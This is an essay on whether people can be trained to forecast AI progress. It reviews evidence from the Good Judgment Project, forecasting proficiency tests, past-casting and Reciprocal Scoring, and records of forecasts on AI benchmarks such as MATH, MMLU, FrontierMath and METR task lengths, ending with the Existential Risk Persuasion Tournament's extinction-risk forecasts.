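Suppose a question is open for four days and the event happens. Ann says 80% from the first day, while Ben waits until the fourth day and says 90%. Their ordinary scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so Ben wins. Schuler and colleagues prefer a score that counts each day Ben missed as a forecast of 50% and gives later days more weight (here 1, 2, 3 and 4). Ann still gets 0.04, but Ben gets (6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.154.

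When Schuler and colleagues used scores that take timing into account, they found no detectable benefit from training or ordinary teams, and only the elite teams of superforecasters still stood out. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and teamwork may take up time and delay people's forecasts. But Mellers and colleagues had found that the benefit of training remained after they allowed for when people first forecast and how often they updated. The two analyses used different methods and reached different conclusions about how much training helped. A question set meant for teaching can avoid differences in timing by having everyone forecast on the same dates.

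Even with that doubt, the experiments are encouraging about transfer from general methods to new topics. People were taught general methods and then used them to forecast coups, elections and missile tests that the lessons had not covered.

### Practice did less than one might hope

A question set mostly offers practice, and the project's evidence on practice is weaker. Many people returned for a second or third year and answered new questions. Among both trained and untrained forecasters, these veterans were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

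People who made more forecasts on each question tended to be more accurate, and in two of the four years, this more frequent forecasting partly accounted for the benefit of training. But the project didn't assign anyone to practise more, and keen or able people may have returned to their forecasts more often. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Updating a forecast also improves its score directly by bringing in new information, whether or not the forecaster learns anything useful for the next question.

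Scores in both groups improved during each year. This may have been learning, but questions also get easier as their deadlines approach.

Practice does seem to have helped some groups. Mellers and colleagues point to earlier studies that found excellent calibration among meteorologists forecasting rain, expert bridge players judging whether they would make a contract, and racetrack bettors. All of them repeatedly made the same kind of judgment and got clear feedback on it. The project's forecasters faced much more varied questions, up to 150 a year on topics from Syrian no-fly zones to Russian missiles, and many of the questions took months to resolve.

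Forecasters also got little feedback beyond their scores and rankings. They couldn't tell from a bad score whether they had chosen the wrong base rate, missed a news story or been unlucky. More repetition and better explanations of scores might make practice more useful for AI forecasters, though the tournament didn't test either.

### Is forecasting a single ability?

If forecasting is largely one ability, organisers could find people who are good at it and expect them to forecast AI well too. Training on one subject might also help with others, but the shared ability may be something that practice doesn't improve, just as height helps people play both basketball and volleyball but doesn't increase with training.

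*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts in the first two years of the tournament. It found that differences in accuracy between forecasters were surprisingly consistent over time. Better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

If the superforecasters had just been lucky in their first year, their scores should have fallen back toward the average in the next. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reported that for two years in a row, they did not. This sustained performance doesn't measure individual talent alone, because the project had put the superforecasters in elite teams, where they worked much harder than everyone else and could learn from each other.

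A forecaster can be consistent over time without being consistent across subjects. Someone could be excellent at forecasting elections and poor at forecasting trade negotiations every year, and their yearly average would look stable. Separate scores for each subject would let researchers check whether the people who do well on one also do well on another. All the tournament's questions were about world politics or closely related events, so even those scores would be weak evidence of how well someone forecasts questions about AI.

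The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters did about as well as domain experts on 38 near-term questions from a contest about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This suggests general skill can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, though it could also mean the specialists were not very good forecasters.

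The institute has also developed a one-hour test to find promising forecasters. It normally takes around 100 questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein, reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy. That is a correlation of about 0.87, which is unusually high for a psychological test.

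*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, gives lower figures. Its author, who took part in the Good Judgment Project, reports that the test explains more than 60% of the variance (a correlation above about 0.77) if it includes forecasting questions, and about 40% (a correlation of about 0.63) with cognitive tasks alone.

*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes forecasting questions with numerical answers. People give five increasing values to show how likely they think different outcomes are. Organisers compare these answers with other people's past forecasts, so they don't need a big tournament, but they still have to wait a month or more for the questions to resolve.

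The cognitive tasks give a result immediately. In some, people continue a pattern or revise a probability given new evidence. Another tests whether large numerators mislead them, as when someone thinks 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10.

According to the essay, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. An organiser could use it to decide who needs basic instruction, but it may not identify great AI forecasters. It also measures people's skill at the time they take it, so it doesn't show how much they could improve.

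None of these studies had people practise on one set of AI questions and then measured their accuracy on another. The training experiments came closest in method because they compared randomly assigned groups on questions that were new to them, but the questions were about geopolitics and the training was a lesson rather than practice. The studies of stable skill show that good forecasters tend to stay good, but not that practising on AI questions makes weaker forecasters more accurate on new ones.

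Karger and colleagues also note that, in a century of work outside forecasting, researchers have found it hard to produce large, repeatable transfer of training, even between problems that differ only on the surface. This is a stronger reason to test a question set than to give up on it, but the designer has to show that the skill transfers.

### Short questions and the habit of expecting little change

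The simplest way to get faster feedback is to ask about things that will happen soon. Karger and colleagues recommend question clusters, which are groups of short-run questions that together track one larger development. For example, a cluster on mass job losses among office workers by 2040 would contain questions about several early signs of those losses. Each sign should be closely related to the long-run outcome but only loosely related to the other signs, so that every question adds information.

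The main weakness is that nobody yet knows which signs are good. Experts choose them largely by intuition, and the outcome that would confirm their choice is decades away. A forecaster could become very good at the short-term questions without getting better at the long-term one.

They could even get worse by picking up the habit Sempere warned about, of expecting little change. He considers such habits especially insidious because people may not know where an intuition came from. They see that it works and apply it to questions where it doesn't.

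If some measure of AI doubles every year, it grows by about 6% in a month. Someone who forecasts no change each month will be nearly right every time, and after a year of good results may feel like an expert. But over five years the measure grows 32-fold, so a forecast of no change would be far too low.

The Good Judgment Project deliberately taught a version of this habit in its scenario training, which warned people against predicting too much change. That is sensible advice when most questions ask whether a government will fall or a war will start within about three months. But it hurt on one question that Mellers and colleagues describe. In September 2011, the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their forecasts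 as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, slightly worse than the 0.655 for untrained people working alone (both scores are halved, as in the table). Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would give these scores. One unlucky question doesn't show that the training was bad, because a forecaster who gives many such events a 20% chance should expect about a fifth of them to happen.

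Forecasts about AI have often been too low. The AI Digest respondents' revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and a model almost immediately reached the programming score that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected by the end of 2030. These misses look more like a systematic error than bad luck. Sempere suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of comparative technological stagnation, much as startups adapted to low interest rates.

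The opposite habit, always expecting rapid change, would be no better. The same AI Digest respondents thought the public would become more concerned about AI than it did, and Mayland's analysis of the Millennium Prize shows how a slow institution can delay the answer to a question about a fast technology. Forecasters need to learn which quantities grow quickly and which depend on committees, courts or public opinion, and they can learn this only if the practice set contains both kinds.

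Good short-term forecasters also disagree about the long term. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects AI to transform the world sooner than the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's risk tournament do. Both groups have good records on short-term questions, so we can't tell from those records which group is right.

The evidence on very long forecasts is mixed. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that nobody had shown an ability to forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. He also cites a 2023 study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a seemingly good Brier score of 0.07. Their forecasts were about slow-moving features of world politics, where expecting little change is a good strategy even over decades, so the score is little evidence that people can forecast AI that far ahead.

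### Practising on the past

Another way to avoid waiting is to forecast events that have already happened. In "past-casting", an organiser picks a question from, say, January 2025, gives people only the information available then, and reveals the answer as soon as they have forecast. A learner could work through several years of tournament questions in one evening. The organiser can also include questions that span years, so someone could forecast five years of AI progress from 2020 and get the result in minutes.

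Sempere mentions an app for this and calls it an imperfect shortcut. The obvious flaw is that people may already know the answers. This is a serious problem for questions about AI, because the people most interested in practising are the ones who followed the news. Someone who has used a 2026 model can't easily ignore how good it is when forecasting from 2022. Even if they don't remember a particular benchmark score, they know that a surprisingly high number is usually a safe guess.

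Obscure questions reduce the problem, because few people remember how many companies had trained a very large model by a given date, or what one chip cost in a given month. Organisers can also supply a fixed packet of old articles, since an ordinary web search would reveal the answer. But choosing what to read is part of forecasting, and if an organiser who knows what happened includes the three articles that turned out to matter, the learner gets no practice at finding them.

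People who train on past questions, such as a set from 2020 to 2025, would also learn the patterns of that period of AI progress. If progress then slows down, or speeds up because AI is doing more of the research, those patterns could mislead them.

Karger and colleagues propose practising in simulated worlds, where forecasters can't recall the outcomes because the events are invented. Forecasters might work with one climate model in which temperatures stay close to the long-term trend and another in which change is exponential, then do similar exercises for pandemics and nuclear deterrence. The aim is for people to notice what kind of world they are in before deciding how much change to expect. If this worked, it would directly address the weakness in Sempere's argument. Karger and colleagues call their proposal an ambitious research program and don't expect transfer to be easy.

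### Scoring people against each other

Intersubjective scoring avoids waiting by replacing the event with other people's opinions. The version that Karger and colleagues favor is called Reciprocal Scoring, and works like this:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and assigns them at random to two teams.
2. Both teams get the same question, such as the chance that AI will do most office work by 2040.
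3. The teams research and discuss it separately, without contact between them.
4. Each member predicts the median forecast of the other team.
5. The organiser works out both medians and rewards each person according to the squared distance between their prediction and the other team's median.

If one team's median is 30% and a member of the other team predicted 25%, the squared distance is 0.05² = 0.0025.

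The method is supposed to make people look for the truth because they can't see what the other team is doing. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, say 100 million after a quick web search, or say 500 million after careful research. Any of these would win the prize, and nobody would gain by switching alone. But if everyone believes that at least one of them will do the careful research, the others have to do it too to match.

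The organiser therefore has to make that belief reasonable. Karger and colleagues would recruit people who care about their reputations, keep team members anonymous so that friends can't coordinate, and require visible contributions to the discussion. Large teams help with private information. If a forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. (This assumes that they search independently, which is generous if none of them reads the language.)

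None of these precautions protects against a mistake that everyone shares. The mathematical model behind the method makes the reason clear. Let θ be the best possible forecast, f the forecast a person submits, and m the average of everyone else's. The person's loss is

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)² + C(e),

where α measures how much they care about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of their effort. The organiser doesn't know θ, so the prize can depend only on the distance between f and m. The model assumes that each person's research gives an estimate that may be too high or too low but is right on average. In that case the best guess about θ is also the best guess about m, and honesty pays.

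Now suppose that everyone's estimates are off by the same amount, b, because they all read the same sources or learned the same habit. The estimates then center on θ + b, and so does m. The distance between f and m doesn't change, so everyone scores just as well however large b is.

A person who avoids the mistake does worse. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, but both teams' medians are 10%. Someone who predicts 60% for the other team has a squared distance of 0.25, while someone who goes along with the crowd has zero. If the event itself decided the scores, the dissenter would have an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the conformist 0.49. (A clever dissenter could privately believe 60% and still predict 10% for the other team, but then the exercise rewards knowing what other people think.)

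This is a particular worry for AI, where skilled forecasters have tended to err in the same direction. If the Forecasting Research Institute had split its panel into two teams for the programming benchmark, each team would probably have predicted the other's forecast well, and both would have wrongly concluded that their forecast of slow progress was good.

Reciprocal Scoring has better support as a way to produce forecasts and find talent. Karger and colleagues report from earlier work that people who predict each other's forecasts are often as accurate as people who predict events directly. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that organisers can identify talented forecasters before any question resolves by how similar their forecasts are to those of their peers. Both results depend on the crowd being reasonably accurate, which researchers can check only on resolved questions.

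A beginner who gives 50% to everything, or who hasn't heard of base rates, could still improve a good deal by trying to match a careful team's forecasts and reading its reasons. An experienced forecaster who already thinks like the team has less to gain, and could give up a useful disagreement with it.

Karger and colleagues suggest asking for two forecasts on every long-run question, one of the event and one of the other team's forecast. People get quick feedback on the second while they wait for the first to resolve. If the set also includes questions that resolve within a year, organisers can soon check whether the people who best predicted their peers' forecasts also best predicted AI developments.

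## How well have forecasters predicted AI benchmark results?

Benchmark questions are the part of AI forecasting most like a meteorologist's daily work, because similar questions recur and often resolve within a year. If practice builds skill in AI forecasting, these questions are a good place to look for that improvement.

### Six questions on Hypermind

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group paid for six questions on Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each. Two were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. The other four were each about the best score on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

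One of the benchmarks, MATH, contains competition problems without answer options. Another, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test with questions from high-school, college and professional exams. Of the remaining two, one tested whether a model could recognize what happens in a video, and the other tested whether it could still classify images correctly after they had been altered to fool it.

The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The crowd expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast wild. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, also expected slower progress than the crowd. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

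| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. AI did worse than people had expected only on the altered images, which test reliability more than ability.

Google published the MATH score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. People would then have concluded that forecasters had overestimated progress rather than underestimated it.

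Steinhardt wondered whether the forecasters had tried hard enough. If they hadn't, small prizes may be the reason. With 60 to 70 people taking part, the average payout was about $20 per benchmark per year. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a forecast could be. That suits a quantity that rises slowly, but a single paper can raise the top score on a benchmark sharply. A forecaster who thought that MATH would probably stay near 10%, with a small chance of a jump to 50%, could have combined several peaks into one forecast on Metaculus but not on Hypermind.

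The limit on forecast width probably explains little of the miss on MATH. Lifland thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no limit on its width, and they gave roughly a 75% chance that the 2026 score would be below the one AI reached in 2022. For MMLU, Lifland gave a 40% chance that being able to forecast more widely would have put the result inside his range.

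Steinhardt hoped that a year of practice would mean fewer surprises in 2023. This time he also published his own forecasts, in July 2022. A year later, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%. On MATH, though, Steinhardt thought the forecasters did better than he did, because their range was narrower and still contained the result.

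Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, about level, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament, with Hypermind last. The middle of this ranking is shaky because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, and Steinhardt judged its forecasts partly by how well they agreed with a newer 2024 forecast from Metaculus, which he was also ranking. Later results supported his view that the tournament's superforecasters had been too cautious. They had given four AI outcomes that came true an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

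MATH soon stopped being a useful benchmark. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a selection of 500 of its problems, although 52% had once seemed implausibly high.

### What Steinhardt learned from his own forecast

Steinhardt had written down why he expected MATH scores to rise and roughly how much each reason would add. When the question resolved, he could check the reasons as well as the total. The table gives his figures in percentage points.

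| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among a model's many answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training material | 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training data in general | left out | 2 |

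He had found it easy to imagine a total rise of 14 points because he expected only some of these things to happen, and he now accounted for 18. The right-hand column is partly guesswork because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4, the model behind the new record. The zero in the top row is also misleading. Researchers did find a better way to choose among answers, worth about 10 points, but they used training data that the rules excluded.

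The forecaster found two oversights when he reviewed his forecast, neither of which he could have found from its good score alone. He had forgotten a whole source of improvement and the possibility that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respect. On MMLU, he noticed that several known techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally documented the results of using them.

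Most of the numbers in the table are useless for forecasting another benchmark, but the questions behind them carry over better: what nobody has tried yet, who has a reason to try it, whether the rules allow it, and whether anyone will publish the score.

The last of these mattered on two benchmarks in the AI Digest's 2025 survey. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, the final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that two rival models would have beaten it if anyone had tested them. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, many forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them. Forecasters can ask the same question about other benchmarks, but they have to work out the answer for each one.

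A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested also looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. Scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One striking case chosen in hindsight isn't a base rate, but a forecaster could collect score histories from twenty benchmarks before the next one is released.

Steinhardt also thought that general practice in calibration had helped him. His median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the tournament experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasts put the chance of the score exceeding his 95th percentile at 7% and theirs at 15%, compared with 5% for a well-placed 95th percentile. This is one person's explanation of one forecast, but a teaching set would aim for this kind of transfer.

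### Metaculus's wider record

Two benchmarks are a very small sample. In 2023 Metaculus scored its forecasts on every AI question it had resolved, 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. On the yes-or-no questions, the combined forecast that weighted forecasters by track record had a Brier score of 0.182, better than the Community Prediction's 0.207.

For numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which turns one numerical question into many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the benchmark result will be below 1%, below 2%, and so on. A forecaster's distribution implies a probability for each threshold, and the final score is the average of the Brier scores for these questions. Suppose the allowed range is 0 to 100%, and a forecaster is certain that the answer will be 40%. If it turns out to be 50%, they were completely wrong about every threshold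 between 40% and 50% and right about the others, so they score 0.10.

The Community Prediction averaged 0.096 on this measure, about what confident guesses would score if each missed by a tenth of the allowed range. Treating every value as equally likely would have scored 0.172. Metaculus calculated that a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Luck could have affected the results more on the yes-or-no questions. Metaculus simulated the 64 outcomes many times, assuming that the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. Even then, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. An earlier analysis of a smaller selection of the site's AI questions found a score of 0.237 and described the crowd as near chance. With so few questions, the score can depend heavily on which ones are included.

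These averages cover many topics besides benchmarks, including new laws, funding and company strategy. Prieto analysed the 69 resolved questions of the AI Progress tournament by type. He found no sign of bias when he pooled all the questions, but benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly.

A practice set needs that kind of mixture, though Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark quantities had much to do with AI progress. One was the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

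### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest's survey organisers recruited respondents mainly through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually no more than five years, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

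| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
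| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

(RE-Bench is not a percentage: 1 is the score of a human expert. The share of ranges for OSWorld may predate a correction that raised the result from 66.3%.)

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly as many as should have. This is a much better record than Hypermind's in 2022. However, only about two in five respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

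The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, raising the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. The 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question, gave o3 only 18.7%.

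On Cybench, the respondents' forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Besides expecting companies to hide their scores, some had judged the problems hard without extending the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts were seven points too high. They had argued that companies worked hard to improve on it and that scores usually rise fast until they approach the maximum. Epoch AI considers those arguments broadly right and doesn't think forecasters should change much because of the miss.

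Some mistakes were easier to fix. Some people forecast an average RE-Bench score above about 1.82, the highest possible under the limits the survey gave for each of the seven tasks. OSWorld's managers changed most of its tasks in July, so the test at the end of the year differed somewhat from the one people had forecast.

The survey gave less practice at telling apart larger views of AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but they were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two staff from the AI Futures Project, whose members expected very fast progress, placed in the top 16 of 413. Forecasting higher scores than the crowd helped them on Cybench but hurt them on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified.

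Respondents also did worse on questions about what companies would conclude from their tests. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' risks in cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%). These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

### The expert panel and the results of 2026

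The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to follow the same people for years. The panel's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute sends out new questions roughly every month, asks for written reasons, and plans to continue through 2028. It repeats some questions so it can eventually compare a person's early forecasts with their later ones.

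The panel's early benchmark forecasts were mostly too low. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, the median forecast for 2026 was 14%, or about two correct answers, while GPT-5.2 scored 33%, or five. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the problems change over time, so later models could score lower, but the answer to the question can't be less than 33%.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had forecast a best LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but he reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was also more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, forecasting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

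The AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast the 40% figure, most of them more than six months before Todd joined the panel. So a group of mostly junior enthusiasts did better on this benchmark than a panel of distinguished experts. The enthusiasts may have known more about benchmarks. They may also have expected fast progress in general, and been right because progress was fast in that period.

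Despite its recent experience, the panel made year-end forecasts in spring 2026 that AI nearly reached before the survey closed. The forecasts were for a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

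Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience. In January 2026, she forecast the length of task that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and the record at the time was just under five hours. By early March she considered this forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she later reviewed ten of her less numerical predictions, five months before they were due.

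Early reviews like these make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. If a question asks for the best score by 31 December, reviewers may know by March that a forecast was too low, but they can't know that one was too high until the year ends. For example, Todd thinks his forecast that AI companies' revenue will reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may be too high, but nobody can confirm that yet. Even allowing for this, forecasts fell far short of FrontierMath's rise to 94%.

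Todd took two lessons from his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also measured gains in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so it helps to work with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Doubling the odds raises a score of 10% to about 18%, 50% to 67%, and 80% to 89%. The Hypermind crowd's first MATH forecast implied that the odds would double in a year, with the score rising from 6.9% to 12.7%. The odds actually rose almost 14-fold. The next year, they rose 2.3-fold as the score went from 50.3% to 69.6%. A forecaster who had learned to think in odds would have been well prepared for the 2023 result but just as surprised by Minerva's.

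### Did forecasters improve?

The misses look smaller in the AI Digest survey than in Steinhardt's first round, but almost everything else had changed too. Hypermind's entrants had small prizes and a restrictive interface. The survey's respondents were different people forecasting different benchmarks, and they had recent scores to start from and, in most cases, the news about o3. The panel's low forecasts also came after the survey's good ones, which doesn't fit with forecasters steadily learning.

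Hypermind comes closest to a repeated test because it used the same benchmarks two years in a row, and its crowd mispredicted the MMLU result both times. But the entrants may have changed between years, and some may have left old forecasts in place. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. He could be right, but he has less than a year of results since then.

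In 2022, Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he changed his mind after one round, in 2023, when the experts seemed to do better. He suggested that his earlier impression came from casual conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and carried a small reward. People who volunteer a formal forecast may also know more than those who don't. Either explanation could make experts appear to have improved even if they had learned nothing.

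More benchmarks from the same year would not help much, because their results depend on the same few events. Both records that settled Steinhardt's 2023 questions relied on GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it four months later, every forecaster's scores on both questions would have been different. Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey also tend to rise together, because a model that is better at one is usually better at the rest.

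A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If n forecasting errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to 5/3, or fewer than two. A hundred benchmarks would still be worth slightly less than two. Nor would it help to recruit more forecasters, because 421 people who forecast 2025 have still seen only one 2025. To separate skill from a lucky match between a person's optimism and the pace of that year, researchers would need the same people's forecasts from several years, preferably including one in which progress was slower than expected.

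## What happened when forecasters and AI experts tried to persuade each other?

Forecasters might learn faster from each other than by collecting several years of results. A superforecaster who has never trained an AI model could ask someone who has, and an AI researcher could learn to start from a base rate. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 169 people in 2022 and 22 people in 2023.

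### Paying for explanations that help

In a hybrid persuasion-forecasting tournament, people earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improve other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues proposed the idea because it is hard to learn from a probability without an explanation. Forecasters can be right for bad reasons or wrong despite understanding the subject well, and readers can't identify these cases from the scores alone.

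Simply paying people to be persuasive would be a mistake, since the best talker may be wrong. Under the rule that Karger and colleagues suggest, an explanation earns credit only if it moves readers toward what actually happens. Suppose a reader's first forecast is p, the explanation changes it by Δ, and the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The credit is the reader's Brier score before reading minus the score after:

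(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

The organiser averages this over everyone who read the explanation. Say three people have forecast whether AI will pass a mathematics test by December, and an engineer then explains why she expects it to.

| Reader | Before | After | Credit if AI passes | Credit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 30% | 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32 | 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 |
| Tom | 40% | 50% | 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
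| Lena | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Luck matters a lot on one question, but over many questions explanations earn credit only if they tend to move readers closer to the true probability. For Priya, the break-even point is a true probability of 20%, halfway between her two forecasts. If the true probability is 15%, the engineer was right that Priya's forecast was too low but moved it too far, and will lose credit on average.

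Karger and colleagues want teams to have a reason to accept good explanations as well as resist bad ones. If one team's arguments substantially changed the other team's forecasts and made them less accurate, the researchers would consider that useful to know, because it would mean that the explanations people find convincing aren't the ones that help.

The rule works only on questions that resolve. One of the main questions the tournament's participants argued about was whether AI will kill everyone by 2100, and nobody can use the rule to score that argument soon enough for the score to be useful.

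### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, pandemics and bioweapons, nuclear war and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts have the two numbers the other way round.)

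According to the recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would spend at least three hours a week over three to four months and earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. This pay was far higher than the few dollars per question in the AI Progress tournament. Participants also got a forecasting lesson that had improved accuracy in a randomized trial.

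Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the set-up in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). There were four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts privately, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and people revised their forecasts.
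3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and people revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone had to forecast the major risks, such as human extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

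For short-term questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate nobody, so people gave their own forecasts on the extinction questions without reward. They then earned money by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, a form of Reciprocal Scoring.

Cash prizes for persuasion went to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful. This rule is weaker than the one in the original proposal, because teammates may vote for an explanation they liked even if their forecasts became worse after reading it.

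### Hardly anyone changed their mind

The biggest disagreement was about AI. The table shows the typical forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| First private forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, entirely because the experts lowered their forecast. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them further from the experts. The experts' forecast was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

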